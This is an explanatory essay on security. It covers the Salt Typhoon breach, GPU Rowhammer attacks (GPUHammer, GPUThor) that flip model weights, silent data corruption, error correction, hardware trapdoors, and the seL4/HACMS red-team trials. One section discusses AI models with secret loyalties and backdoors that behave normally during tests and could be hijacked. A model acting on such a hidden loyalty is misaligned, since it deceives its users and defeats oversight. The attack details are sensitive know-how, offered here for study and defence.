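American telephone companies already provide lawful access, because a 1994 law requires them to be able to carry out wiretaps. In 2024 Salt Typhoon, a group of hackers linked to the Chinese government, broke into several of these companies, and newspapers reported that the group had reached the wiretap systems. That November the FBI and CISA confirmed that the hackers had stolen call records and compromised the private communications of a small number of people, mainly in government or politics. The hackers had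 also copied "certain information that was subject to U.S. law enforcement requests" under court orders.

That statement didn't say the hackers got in through the wiretap systems or used them to start their own taps, so it is weaker evidence against lawful access than some critics suggest. But the records of who is under surveillance are valuable in themselves, because a foreign spy agency could use them to learn which of its people the FBI has noticed.

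### AI models that secretly serve someone

An insider at an AI company could try something similar with a model. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn about secret loyalties, in which a model appears to serve its users but advances the interests of the person who arranged its training. They mainly worry about a small group seizing power, for instance after an army comes to depend on such models. Models that help build their successors could also pass the loyalty on.

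This would be more flexible than the backdoors that Hu and colleagues planted, which produced one fixed command after a trigger. A loyal model might need no trigger, because it could look for opportunities by itself. But it would need much better judgement to recognise what would help its master and to behave normally during tests.

Whether an outsider could take over such a model probably depends on how the loyalty works. If the model obeys whoever can produce a valid digital signature, an intruder who can edit the weights might replace the public key, just as Juniper's intruders replaced Q. Hu and colleagues' payload may be even easier to take over, because it downloads a script from a web address that somebody else can buy if the attacker forgets to renew it. If training has spread loyalty to a particular person across billions of weights, the loyalty would be harder to redirect, and the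 intruder might have to retrain the model.

Comparing a model's weights with the publisher's original won't reveal a secret loyalty that was there before release. Davidson and colleagues recommend testing models for secret loyalties and protecting their development against tampering by insiders. For example, a company could keep a complete record of the training data and require two people to approve every change to the data. This would slow research a little. These measures wouldn't stop a conspiracy that included the company's leaders, so outsiders would need access to the records too.

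Nobody has publicly confirmed a real case of a model with a secret loyalty, and the closest incidents are much cruder. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about unrelated subjects such as baseball, so users noticed within hours. xAI said that someone had changed the chatbot's written instructions without authorisation. The incident did not involve the model's weights.

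## GPUHammer: bit flips in the memory that holds a model

A signature can show that nobody has changed a model's weights file, but an attacker may still be able to change the weights after the computer loads them into memory. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) did this on a graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI models. They made an image-recognition model useless by flipping a single bit.

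### How reading one row changes another

A memory chip stores each bit as electric charge in a tiny cell. The charge leaks, so the chip has to refresh every cell many times a second. To read one cell, the chip has to open its entire row, and each opening makes cells in nearby rows leak a little faster. If a program opens the same row often enough between two refreshes, a bit in a neighbouring row can flip. Engineers call this Rowhammer and have known about it in ordinary computer memory for over a decade.

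Access rules don't stop the attacker, because he only reads his own memory, which he is allowed to do.

Memory makers added a defence in which the chip looks for rows that a program opens unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early. On Nvidia's A6000, a workstation GPU with 48 gigabytes of memory, Lin and colleagues found that this defence could apparently track only 16 rows in each bank, a block of thousands of rows. Bits flipped only when they hammered 17 or more rows in turn. The weakest cells flipped after about 12,300 openings of a nearby row.

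"GPUHammer" found eight weak bits in the four memory banks it tested. It found none with the same attack on two other Nvidia GPUs, the A100 and the RTX 3080.

To damage someone else's model, an attacker has to run a program on the same GPU, which is possible where cloud customers take turns on one. The model also has to be stored in memory that contains a weak bit. To arrange this, the attacker first allocates a lot of memory and searches it for weak bits, then releases the piece that contains one just before the victim's program allocates memory. The memory manager used in the test, which is popular for AI work, immediately reuses released memory, so the model can end up in that piece.

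### One bit in one weight

The models in the test stored each weight in 16 bits, as a sign *s* (one bit), an exponent *E* (five bits) and a fraction *m* (ten bits):

weight = (−1)^*s* × 2^(*E* − 15) × (1 + *m*/1024)

For a weight of 0.5, *s* and *m* are 0 and *E* is 14, or 01110 in binary. Flipping the first digit of the exponent gives 11110, which is 30, and the weight becomes 2^15, or 32,768, while other flips change it much less.

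| Bit flipped in a weight of 0.5 | New weight |
|---|---|
| Lowest bit of the fraction | 0.5005 |
| Seventh-lowest bit of the fraction | 0.53125 |
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Top bit of the exponent | 32,768 |

A neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds up the results, so one weight of 32,768 drowns out all the others.

Two of the weak bits lined up with the top bit of the exponent. By flipping either one, Lin and colleagues cut the average accuracy of five image-recognition models from 71% to less than 0.1%, no better than guessing among the 1,000 kinds of object in the test. These are the worst results from 50 attempts per model, each on a different weight, but eight attempts were usually enough. Two other weak bits lined up with the fraction, and flipping them lowered accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

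The researchers didn't test language models. Many of those use another 16-bit format, bfloat16, which has a longer exponent, but the exponent's top bit is in the same place. Flipping that bit would turn 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10^38. The model's output would probably be nonsense, so the user would notice. A backdoor would be harder to notice, and Lin and colleagues cite earlier work that planted backdoors in models by flipping bits. But an attacker with eight weak bits couldn't make a Lazarus edit, which changes tens of thousands of weights.

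### Chips that miscalculate by themselves

Bits also flip without any attacker. Cosmic rays can disturb a circuit, and chips can have manufacturing defects or wear out. In *Cores that don't count*, Google engineers (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) described "mercurial" processor cores that occasionally gave wrong answers but otherwise seemed fine. They reported a few such cores per several thousand machines. Such errors are called silent data corruption because they trigger no warning.

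In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) looked for these errors during 35 million GPU-hours of training at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. They found 18 incidents and 13 faulty GPUs. That is one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, or about one every eight days on a cluster of 10,000 GPUs. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites an estimate of a similar rate for Google's Gemini models, one event every week or two.

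These faults are very hard to reproduce. Lei and colleagues had one faulty GPU repeat the same matrix multiplication 920,000 times. The GPU nearly always returned the correct value, −8.58 × 10^20. The wrong answers were a number close to zero, a large number with the opposite sign, and infinity.

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, studied 23 defective GPUs, also at ByteDance. Tests before the GPUs went into service caught only a quarter of the faults, and 40% appeared after about a year. The chip supplier's analysis suggests that heavy use slowly changes the electrical resistance of the circuits. In one case, engineers restarted a training run ten times from the same saved point. Some runs went wrong at different moments, and others were fine. Engineers usually suspect their own code first and can lose weeks looking for a bug that doesn't exist.

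Standard stress tests missed more than 60% of the defective GPUs. (Lei and colleagues credit Nvidia's diagnostic tool with finding about 70%, but that still leaves three in ten.)

In a Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs, silent corruption or other numerical errors caused 37 unexpected interruptions, according to *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026). Engineers traced all 37 to seven machines.

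### A reliable whole from unreliable parts

Nobody can build a chip that never fails, but engineers can combine unreliable parts into something much more reliable. The simplest way is to keep three copies of each bit and go with the majority. If each copy is wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, the majority is wrong when two or three copies are:

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³

For *p* = 0.001, this is about 0.000003, so tripling the memory makes errors more than 300 times rarer. Five copies would reduce it to about one in 100 million. The same method works for calculations if several machines perform each step and pass on the most common answer.

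Error-correcting codes achieve something similar with much less extra memory. Suppose a computer has to protect four bits, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. It adds three check bits, which record whether the number of ones is odd or even in three groups:

1. *a*, *b* and *d*
2. *a*, *c* and *d*
3. *b*, *c* and *d*

If only *b* flips, the first and third checks fail. Only *b* is in exactly those two groups, so the computer flips *b* back. But if *a* and *b* both flip, the second and third checks fail, just as they would if only *c* had flipped. The computer would then flip *c*, leaving three wrong bits instead of two.

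A fourth check bit, which covers all the others, prevents this. Its check fails after one flip but passes after two, so the computer detects the double flip and doesn't attempt a repair. Such a code corrects one flipped bit and detects two. After three flips the last check fails again, so the computer treats them as a single flip and changes a fourth bit.

Longer blocks need proportionally fewer check bits. The A6000 appears to use one byte of check bits for every 16 bytes of data, which takes up 6.25% of the memory, or 3 of its 48 gigabytes. Nvidia hasn't published its error-correcting code. Eight check bits are one too few to detect every double flip among 128 data bits, so either this layout is slightly wrong or some double flips go undetected. In the GPUHammer tests, turning on error correction slowed AI programs by 3–10%. Error correction would also have stopped the attack, which flipped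 only one bit at a time. Many systems leave it off to save that memory and time.

Such codes protect stored data, but they can't detect errors the processor made when calculating it. Zheng and colleagues' GPUs had error-correcting memory, but it didn't catch the GPUs' faults. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), a large simulation of faults inside a GPU, found that most of the resulting bit-flip errors changed more than one bit anyway.

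Repeating every calculation three times would triple the cost of training, so Lei and colleagues use a shortcut. If a GPU has multiplied two matrices A and B to get C, then

C × **1** = A × (B × **1**)

where **1** is a column of ones, so that C × **1** adds up each row of C. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, the full multiplication takes a billion multiplications, while the check takes about three million simple steps. Rounding causes small mismatches even on a healthy GPU, so the system repeats suspicious calculations when the GPU would otherwise be idle. Together with some other checks, this slowed training by only 0.86%.

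### Could data last for millions of years?

In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman use error correction to help argue that AI as capable as people could let an institution pursue fixed goals for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. People have never managed this, partly because leaders die and their successors want other things. An AI system that understood the institution's goals could be copied exactly and consulted indefinitely. Error correction would deal with small hardware faults, and copies in distant places would survive an earthquake or a fire.

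Keeping enough copies of a model and repairing them regularly can protect it from random bit flips for a very long time. For a 16-gigabyte model, a pessimistic assumption is that each stored bit has a one-in-a-thousand chance of flipping every year. Once a year, somebody compares all the copies and restores each bit to the majority value. With three copies, about 380,000 bits would go wrong in the first year. With 11 copies, about 59 would go wrong in a million years. With 21, the chance of even one wrong bit in a million years would be about one in 22 billion. Good error-correcting codes could do this with far less storage, although somebody or something would still have to keep making the repairs.

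Forethought notes that error correction preserves data but doesn't prevent changes that come from processing the data correctly. An AI system that keeps learning may end up with different goals even if no bit flips by accident. Error correction would also preserve a backdoor, just as every customer who installed Juniper's altered software got an accurate copy of the intruder's constant.

The calculation also assumes that faults are independent. The three researchers think this is reasonable for small hardware faults but not for larger events, such as a meteor destroying a whole computer, so they want copies in many places.

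Keeping copies far apart doesn't help if they share a defect. In the example with three copies and a fault probability of 0.001, suppose a tenth of the faults affect all the copies at once, perhaps because the same faulty program wrote them. The majority is then wrong with a probability of about 0.0001, more than thirty times the earlier figure, and adding a hundred copies would hardly reduce it. Similarly, all the faults that Lei and colleagues confirmed in ByteDance's GPUs recurred on the same devices, so running a calculation three times on one of those GPUs is much less reassuring than running it once on each of three different GPUs.

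### Attackers against error correction

Attackers are a more serious problem for the independence assumption, because they can cause faults on purpose and repeat the ones that work. After GPUHammer, Nvidia urged customers to turn on error correction (The Hacker News, 2025). Three new attacks, GPUBreach, GDDRHammer and GeForge, followed in April 2026. They targeted the GPU's page tables, which record the parts of memory each program may use. A processor can follow the table correctly and still let a program into another program's memory if a bit in the table has flipped.

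GPUBreach was the most powerful of the three. According to The Hacker News (2026), it could steal secret keys from an Nvidia cryptography library and take over the whole computer. This worked even with an active IOMMU, the hardware that limits which parts of main memory a GPU can reach. Google paid the researchers a $600 reward. According to heise online's *GPUBreach*, Google has paid as much as $43,000 for serious holes in its Chrome browser.

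Error correction still stopped all of these attacks. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) then showed how to flip far more bits. Earlier attackers had spent much of their time opening decoy rows to overload the chip's defence. The GPUThor team discovered that this defence acted only about once in every 72 refresh intervals, so they could hammer the important rows much harder in between. The table shows how many flips each attack caused on the A6000 with error correction off.

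| Attack | Published | Flips per gigabyte | Beat error correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 2025 | 16 | No |
| GeForge | April 2026 | 18 | No |
| GPUBreach | April 2026 | 45 | No |
| GDDRHammer | April 2026 | 758 | No |
| GPUThor | September 2026 | 114,488 | Yes |

A bank on this GPU has about eight million blocks of 16 bytes. If GPUThor's 14,311 flips per bank landed at random, about 12 blocks in each bank would contain two flips, or 49 blocks across the four banks tested. The researchers counted 53. So the flips look roughly independent, as the theory assumes, and error correction failed because there were so many. Doubling the number of flips quadruples the number of pairs that share a block. At GPUHammer's rate of two flips per bank, only about one bank in eight million would have such a pair.

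The attacker can't choose which cells are weak, but he needs to find only one block with two or three weak bits. He can then arrange for something valuable to be stored there.

With error correction on, Lin and colleagues' new attack caused 94 double flips and one triple flip in four banks, or about one an hour. The hardware detected the double flips, and the GPU shut down until somebody reset it. An attacker could use this to repeatedly take a shared machine offline, and recovery in a cloud can take 20 minutes.

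But the shutdown came about ten milliseconds after the detection, and programs could keep using the corrupted data until then. The researchers needed less than one millisecond to take over the host computer if its IOMMU was off. The triple flip let them take over the computer even when the IOMMU was on, because the GPU wrongly treated it as a single flip, changed a fourth bit and recorded a successful repair. Finding suitable bits took four days, and the final attack took less than two minutes.

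The researchers could test error correction only on the A6000, because their cloud provider didn't let them enable it on the other GPUs. They also assumed that the attacker had sole use of the machine, which makes it easier to predict where data will go. The attack caused no bit flips on the newer GPUs they tried, or on those with high-bandwidth memory. The data-centre chips that train and run the largest models use this stacked memory, so those models are probably safe from this attack for now.

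Several of the weaknesses come from design choices. Nvidia could presumably stop programs from using data that the hardware has detected as corrupt, though nobody has published what that would cost. Memory makers could deal with the cause by counting how often a program opens each row and refreshing the neighbouring rows before their bits flip. The standard for DDR5, a newer type of main memory, describes such counters, but in 2025 the GPUHammer team knew of no commercial system that used them. A stronger error-correcting code would handle more flips but take up more memory and bandwidth. A cloud company could also give each customer a whole GPU. That would cost more and protect customers from each other, but it wouldn't stop a malicious program from taking over its own host.

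### Chips altered in the factory

Error correction relies on the chip being built to store the right bits. Someone at the factory, or someone who can put pressure on the manufacturer, could add a trapdoor, a hidden circuit that gives an attacker control when a program does something unusual. Error correction can't repair a trapdoor, because the chip is working as its builder intended. Taking a majority vote among the outputs of several chips wouldn't help if they all came from the same production line and had the same trapdoor. Proofs about software don't help either, since they hold only if the hardware follows its design.

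Researchers have shown that a trapdoor can be very hard to find. It can be a tiny component that collects a little charge each time a program performs a rare operation, then changes a permission bit once it is full. Ordinary tests are unlikely to repeat that operation often enough to trigger it. Some supporters of the design-choice argument think the NSA has probably ordered American chipmakers to add trapdoors, but they have no direct evidence.

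A buyer could use three chips from manufacturers that are unlikely to conspire, and accept an answer only if at least two chips agree. This protects the answer but makes leaks more likely. If each chip has a 1% chance of containing a trapdoor, the chance that at least two do is about 0.03%. But a single chip with a trapdoor could send out the working data, and the chance that at least one has a trapdoor is about 3%.

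There are other ways to make hardware that strangers can trust. One is to use chips whose circuits the buyer arranges after purchase. If the buyer arranges them at random, the factory can't know which part of the chip will check passwords. Another is to have thousands of computers repeat the same calculation in public, as blockchains do, but then everyone can see the data. A computer can also produce a mathematical proof that it ran a program correctly, which other computers can check.

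All of these cost vastly more than building a chip that works. That may be acceptable for a short calculation that moves a lot of money. But a model with 8 billion weights does roughly 16 billion additions and multiplications for every token it writes, so hardly anyone could afford to run a language model this way.

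## seL4: software proved correct and then attacked

A proof about software can rule out whole kinds of attack if the chip works as designed. The best evidence comes from seL4, the core of an operating system. Its developers proved it correct, and other engineers then built it into a drone and a helicopter for professional hackers to attack. seL4 is probably the strongest case for the view that insecurity is a design choice.

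The kernel is the core of an operating system. It controls which programs can use which memory and devices, so an attacker who takes it over controls the whole computer. seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel that does as little as possible. It shares out the processor, keeps programs' memory separate and passes messages between programs, while ordinary programs outside it do jobs such as storing files. It has about 10,000 lines of C code. The helicopter's original mission software had about 87,000 lines, not counting the Linux system it ran on.

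### How the proof works

The proof starts from a mathematical specification of what the kernel may do in response to any request. In a simplified example, the specification might let the kernel answer a request for memory with any free block. Code that always picks the lowest-numbered free block meets this specification. If the code picked an occupied block once in a billion requests, the proof would fail, although a tester would probably never see the error.

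A computer checks every step of the proof. But processors don't run C, so a compiler has to translate the code into machine instructions, and compilers have bugs too. The developers therefore also proved that the machine code does what the C code does. Together, the proofs form a chain:

behaviours of the machine code ⊆ behaviours of the C code ⊆ behaviours the specification allows

The sign ⊆ means that everything in the set on its left is also in the set on its right. If the specification never allows one program to overwrite another's memory, the machine code can't allow it either.

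Programs on seL4 need a capability for everything they use, and a policy sets out how much access each program may have. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article by seL4's developers, describes their proof that no program can gain more access than the policy allows, change data the policy doesn't let it change, or read another program's data without permission. If a camera program may only send messages to a navigation program, it can change nothing outside itself except the navigation program's incoming message and whether that program is waiting for one. This is true even if an attacker has rewritten the camera program from scratch.

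According to the seL4 white paper, there is also a known limit on how long each kernel operation can take, which matters in an aircraft that must keep adjusting its controls. Engineers calculated a limit of one millisecond for an older ARM processor. ARM had stopped publishing the necessary details about its newer processors, so the engineers couldn't guarantee the same for those in the drone.

Developers have to repeat part of the proof for each kind of processor. After the military trials, seL4 ran on seven kinds, but the proof was complete from specification to machine code only for ARMv7. A project to extend the proof to 64-bit Intel processors left gaps in the last step before the C code.

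### Hackers against a drone and a helicopter

DARPA funded the trials through its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. The trials used a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself. Each had a flight computer, which moved the controls, and a mission computer, which handled the camera and the radio link to the ground. In 2013 the hired attackers, known as the Red Team, broke into the original helicopter and could have crashed it or sent it anywhere they liked.

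Engineers, most of them Boeing staff and not experts in proof, then rebuilt the helicopter's mission computer in stages:

1. They put the old software, including Linux, into a virtual machine (a simulated computer) on top of seL4. This made nothing safer by itself.
2. They split the software between several virtual machines, with narrow channels between them.
3. They rewrote the critical parts, such as the one that checks whether a command really comes from the ground station. They left the camera software on Linux.
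4. They worked out what an attacker inside each part could still do to the others.

The engineers expected the camera's Linux system to have holes. Their design let attackers break into it without reaching anything important.

Fisher reports in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that the attackers had the source code and all the relevant documents, and took part in design meetings. DARPA's *HACMS* adds that they had six weeks to attack the rebuilt helicopter and then received access to its camera system.

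| Test | What the attackers had | What they reached | What stayed closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original vehicles | Remote access | Control of the whole vehicle | Nothing important |
| Rebuilt helicopter, from outside | Source code, documents and six weeks | No way in | Mission and flight computers |
| Rebuilt vehicles, from inside | Full control of the camera's Linux system | The camera software | Encryption keys and flight control |
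| Rebuilt helicopter in flight, with a rogue USB device | A virus in the data recorder | The data recorder | The camera and flight control |

In a demonstration with the quadcopter in April 2017, the attackers first took on an insecure version. They got from the camera software into the rest of the memory, replaced the encryption keys with their own and landed the drone in "hostile territory". On the secure version, they saw only blank memory because of the barrier. They then ran a program that copies itself until the computer is overloaded, which crashed the camera's Linux system and cut off their own access. The drone kept flying, and the operator restarted the camera within seconds.

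The helicopter's final test was less dangerous than DARPA makes it sound when it writes that it was willing to risk the lives of two test pilots, because a safety pilot could switch off the automatic system and fly by hand. The complete proof covered only ARMv7, and the helicopter's mission computer had an Intel processor, so the proof does not support DARPA's description of the attackers as "mathematically guaranteed" to stay inside the camera's partition. The test is still good evidence for the design, but weaker evidence for the theorem.

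In August 2021 DARPA brought the quadcopter to DEF CON, a hacker conference. Gernot Heiser (2021), one of seL4's developers, announced that the hackers had failed completely. They had little time at the conference, so their failure adds little to the evidence from the Red Team's six weeks.

DARPA says that nobody has successfully hacked the system to this day. The attackers' own final report is more cautious. Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017) credits the rebuilt vehicles with "an unprecedented level of security" against many important kinds of attack, but it also describes flaws that remained at the end:

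- An aircraft could cross its geofence, the boundary it was supposed to stay inside, and attackers could make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles. In these cases the specification didn't match what people wanted.
- Radio communications had weaknesses, many of which the programme had decided early on not to address.
- Some engineers misunderstood what their tools guaranteed and thought their systems were safer than they were.

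None of these is a flaw in seL4 itself. The Red Team had also found a replay attack, in which someone records a genuine message and sends it again later. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) points out that HACMS didn't consider how commands that look harmless could make a drone fail. A kernel can't prevent such failures, because its job is to deliver commands to programs allowed to receive them.

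### What the proof takes for granted

Heiser's 2019 *Making the (Software) TCB Trustworthy* listed several things the proof didn't yet cover, including the kernel's start-up code and timing leaks. The table combines his list with other assumptions.

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Memory keeps the bits it stores | An attack like GPUHammer flips a bit that controls access |
| The processor's caches and memory management unit behave like a simplified model | An old entry in a cache still gives access to memory that the kernel has taken back |
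| The start-up code sets the kernel up correctly | A bug creates a wrong permission before the kernel starts enforcing the rules |
| The system's builders give each program the right capabilities | The camera receives access to the encryption keys |
| Nobody learns secrets from timing | One program measures how another has used the cache |
| The specification describes what people want | The kernel or vehicle does exactly what it should, and somebody gets hurt |

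Timing leaks can expose secrets despite a proof that otherwise protects them very well. Two programs may have completely separate memory but share a cache, which holds recently used data so that the processor can fetch it quickly. If the first program fills the cache and some of its data then becomes slow to fetch, this shows that the second program has used that part of the cache. If the data the second program uses depends on a secret key, the first may be able to work out parts of the key without reading the second's memory.

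Mistakes in handing out capabilities are easy to make, because even the quadcopter's small system has tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities. The developers therefore wrote a tool that generates the capabilities from a plan of the components and proves that the two match. But they still argued only informally that the plan made the whole vehicle secure.

The ground vehicle's crash came from a poor model of how quickly it could slow down. If a vehicle travels at speed *v* and brakes with deceleration *a*, it needs a distance of

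*v*² / (2*a*)

to stop. Suppose the vehicle drives at 10 metres per second and its designers assume a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared. It then needs 10 metres, and they can prove that braking 12 metres before an obstacle is safe. If its brakes manage only half that deceleration, it needs 20 metres and hits the obstacle. (These figures are invented.) The proof contains no mistake, and the programmers can check it as often as they like without discovering the problem.

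### Memory-safe languages

Few companies will prove their software correct, but they can prevent some of the same mistakes much more cheaply. A C program might reserve eight bytes of memory for a user's name and use the next byte to record whether she is an administrator, with zero meaning "no". If she enters nine characters and the programmer forgot to check the length, the ninth overwrites the zero and the program treats her as an administrator. This is called a buffer overflow. Other buffer overflows let an attacker overwrite the address of the program's next instruction and make the computer run his own code.

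Memory-safe languages, such as Rust, don't let ordinary code write past the end of a buffer. They either reject the program before it runs or stop it when it tries to write the ninth byte. If the programmer forgets the check, the result is an error message or a crash instead of a break-in.

AdaCore's *Secure by Design Principles* cites Google's Android team, which moved new development from C and C++ to memory-safe languages. Over six years, the share of Android's vulnerabilities caused by memory errors fell from 76% to 24%. AdaCore sells tools for memory-safe programming, but the figures are Google's. A falling share could also mean that other kinds of vulnerability became more common. But if Android started with 100 vulnerabilities a year and the 24 from other causes stayed constant, memory errors would have fallen from 76 a year to about eight, or roughly a quarter of the new total of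 32.

Google got this result without rewriting all its old code. AdaCore says that Amazon also uses Rust for infrastructure such as Firecracker, which its Lambda cloud service runs on. So for new software, at least, continuing to write in C is often a design choice with a feasible alternative. The extra work in switching is mainly training programmers and connecting the new code to the old.

Those connections can be awkward. In HACMS, Boeing's engineers wrote many of the critical parts in Ivory, a language that rules out memory errors and doesn't allow null pointers, which are addresses that point to nothing. The flight computer's existing operating system expected null pointers in some places, so the engineers had to pass it a zero disguised as ordinary data. A language's guarantees don't cover what happens on the other side of such a connection.

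Memory safety also doesn't help when a program accesses memory correctly but does the wrong thing. EchoLeak involved no buffer overflow, and rewriting Juniper's firewall software in Rust would not have stopped it from using the intruder's constant.

### Proofs and the physical world

Tegmark and Omohundro want to use proofs for much more than kernels. They hope to build DNA synthesis machines, drones and AI chips that carry out an action only if it comes with a proof of safety. Critics object that mathematical proofs apply to symbols, while these machines act in a physical world that nobody can describe completely.

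One of their examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a tool that explores every state a design can reach and could rule out design errors for all permitted inputs. But this didn't prove that the rover would land safely, or even that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis programming accounts for about a fifth of the risk. If perfect software removed that fifth and nothing else changed, the failure rate would fall from 50% to 40%.

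Such proofs are even harder in biology. Proving that a new virus is harmless would require a model of what it does inside a human body. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of an unusually simple cell, made of two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated.

In *Provably Safe AI*, Goldhaber and Omohundro (2024) want engineers to build formal models of their fields, grounded in physics, and then design machines whose safety they can prove within those models. One project they propose is a mechanical lock that provably nobody can pick. A sceptic responded by offering to bet up to $10,000, at odds of up to ten to one, that by the end of 2026 either nobody would have tried to make such a lock or the attempt would have failed.

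The lock is a good test because it is much simpler than a virus. To prove that it can't be picked, its designers would still have to state what tools a burglar might use, how worn the metal might be and whether drilling counts as picking. A burglar who worked outside those limits could open the lock without contradicting the proof.

The critics are right about viruses, and probably about most claims that an AI system will never cause harm in the world. Their objection is much weaker for computer security. The rule that one program can't read another's memory is already about symbols, and a chip that usually follows its design connects those symbols to the world quite well. The HACMS attackers failed to get through a barrier of this kind, while the flaws in the ground vehicle and the geofence were closer to the physical world.

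### Can AI write the proofs?

Omohundro also expects AI to take over the work of writing proofs. In July 2024 he and Goldhaber reported that many researchers expected that in about two years AI would prove theorems at the level of people with PhDs. They thought a tool might then produce in an afternoon verified software that would take a team a year. In their hopeful scenario, groups would train a model for this purpose in 2025, people would feed it their existing code, and the world's software vulnerabilities would "rapidly disappear".

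Security holes are still coming to light, including the flaw in Copilot in 2025 and GPUThor in 2026. AI has also become much better at finding and using them. But GPT-6 Astra didn't break into any of the targets that Irregular considered fully hardened, which fits the view that good design still protects against attacks by AI.

AI will probably become useful for proofs too. A language model can invent a false step, but the program that checks the proof will reject it, and the model can try again. Nobody has to trust the model or understand how it found the proof. This is a big advantage over most other uses of AI, where a person has to notice the mistake.

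But a high success rate may not be enough. Meta's system proved 82.6% of Metamath's theorems. If an AI system proved the same share of a program's 1,000 parts correct, 174 would be left without a proof. Some of those might be correct but hard to prove, but an attacker needs only one flawed part. People would have to finish the proofs themselves, rewrite the parts or isolate them as HACMS isolated the camera.

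AI also needs a specification to prove the code against. An attacker can test a suspected hole by trying to break in, and success is obvious, but a proof is useful only if the specification rules out what its users are worried about. Tegmark and Omohundro want people to keep control of this step, with AI helping them check that nothing is missing. That seems sensible, but several of the flaws that Draper Laboratory found were in this step, and making proofs easier to produce wouldn't have removed them. An AI system that wrote both the code and the specification could also make the same mistake in both, and the proof would still succeed.

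Even so, lower costs could make a big difference to ordinary software. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* claims that engineers can build highly secure systems on seL4 for less than traditional testing would cost. This is more believable for a company that uses the finished kernel than for one that would have to pay for its own proof. If AI made it cheap to prove other common components correct, such as file systems and encryption software, many companies could build on those too.

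### Why nobody can do this for a neural network

The proof of seL4 needs a specification, and nobody has one for a language model. Copying a password into a summary is a leak if the summary goes to a stranger, but may be what the user wants if she asked for her own login details. Developers can't express that difference as a mathematical condition on every possible conversation.

Even a simpler neural network has this problem. A self-driving car needs a neural network to recognise pedestrians because no one can write down which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian.

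Engineers can specify narrower properties. For an image classifier *f* and a particular picture *x*, they can try to prove that

*f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every picture *x*′ whose pixels all differ from those of *x* by at most ε

This means that no change smaller than ε can alter the answer for that picture, but the answer can still be wrong. A network that calls every picture a cat passes this test every time. The guarantee also doesn't cover a backdoor whose trigger changes the pixels by more than ε.

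This is one reason why Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the verified systems people deploy generally won't be neural networks. They also suggest that an AI system nobody understands could still be useful if it had to supply a proof of safety with each action it recommends. A small, trusted program would check the proof before the action went ahead.

The closest equivalent for today's models is how HACMS treated the quadcopter's camera. The camera software found objects in the video and could pass the rest of the system only rectangles marking their positions. A hacked camera could send false rectangles but not motor commands. This worked because the drone needed very little information from its camera. An assistant that writes emails, however, has to produce free text, and a kernel that delivers the text correctly has no way to check whether it contains a secret.
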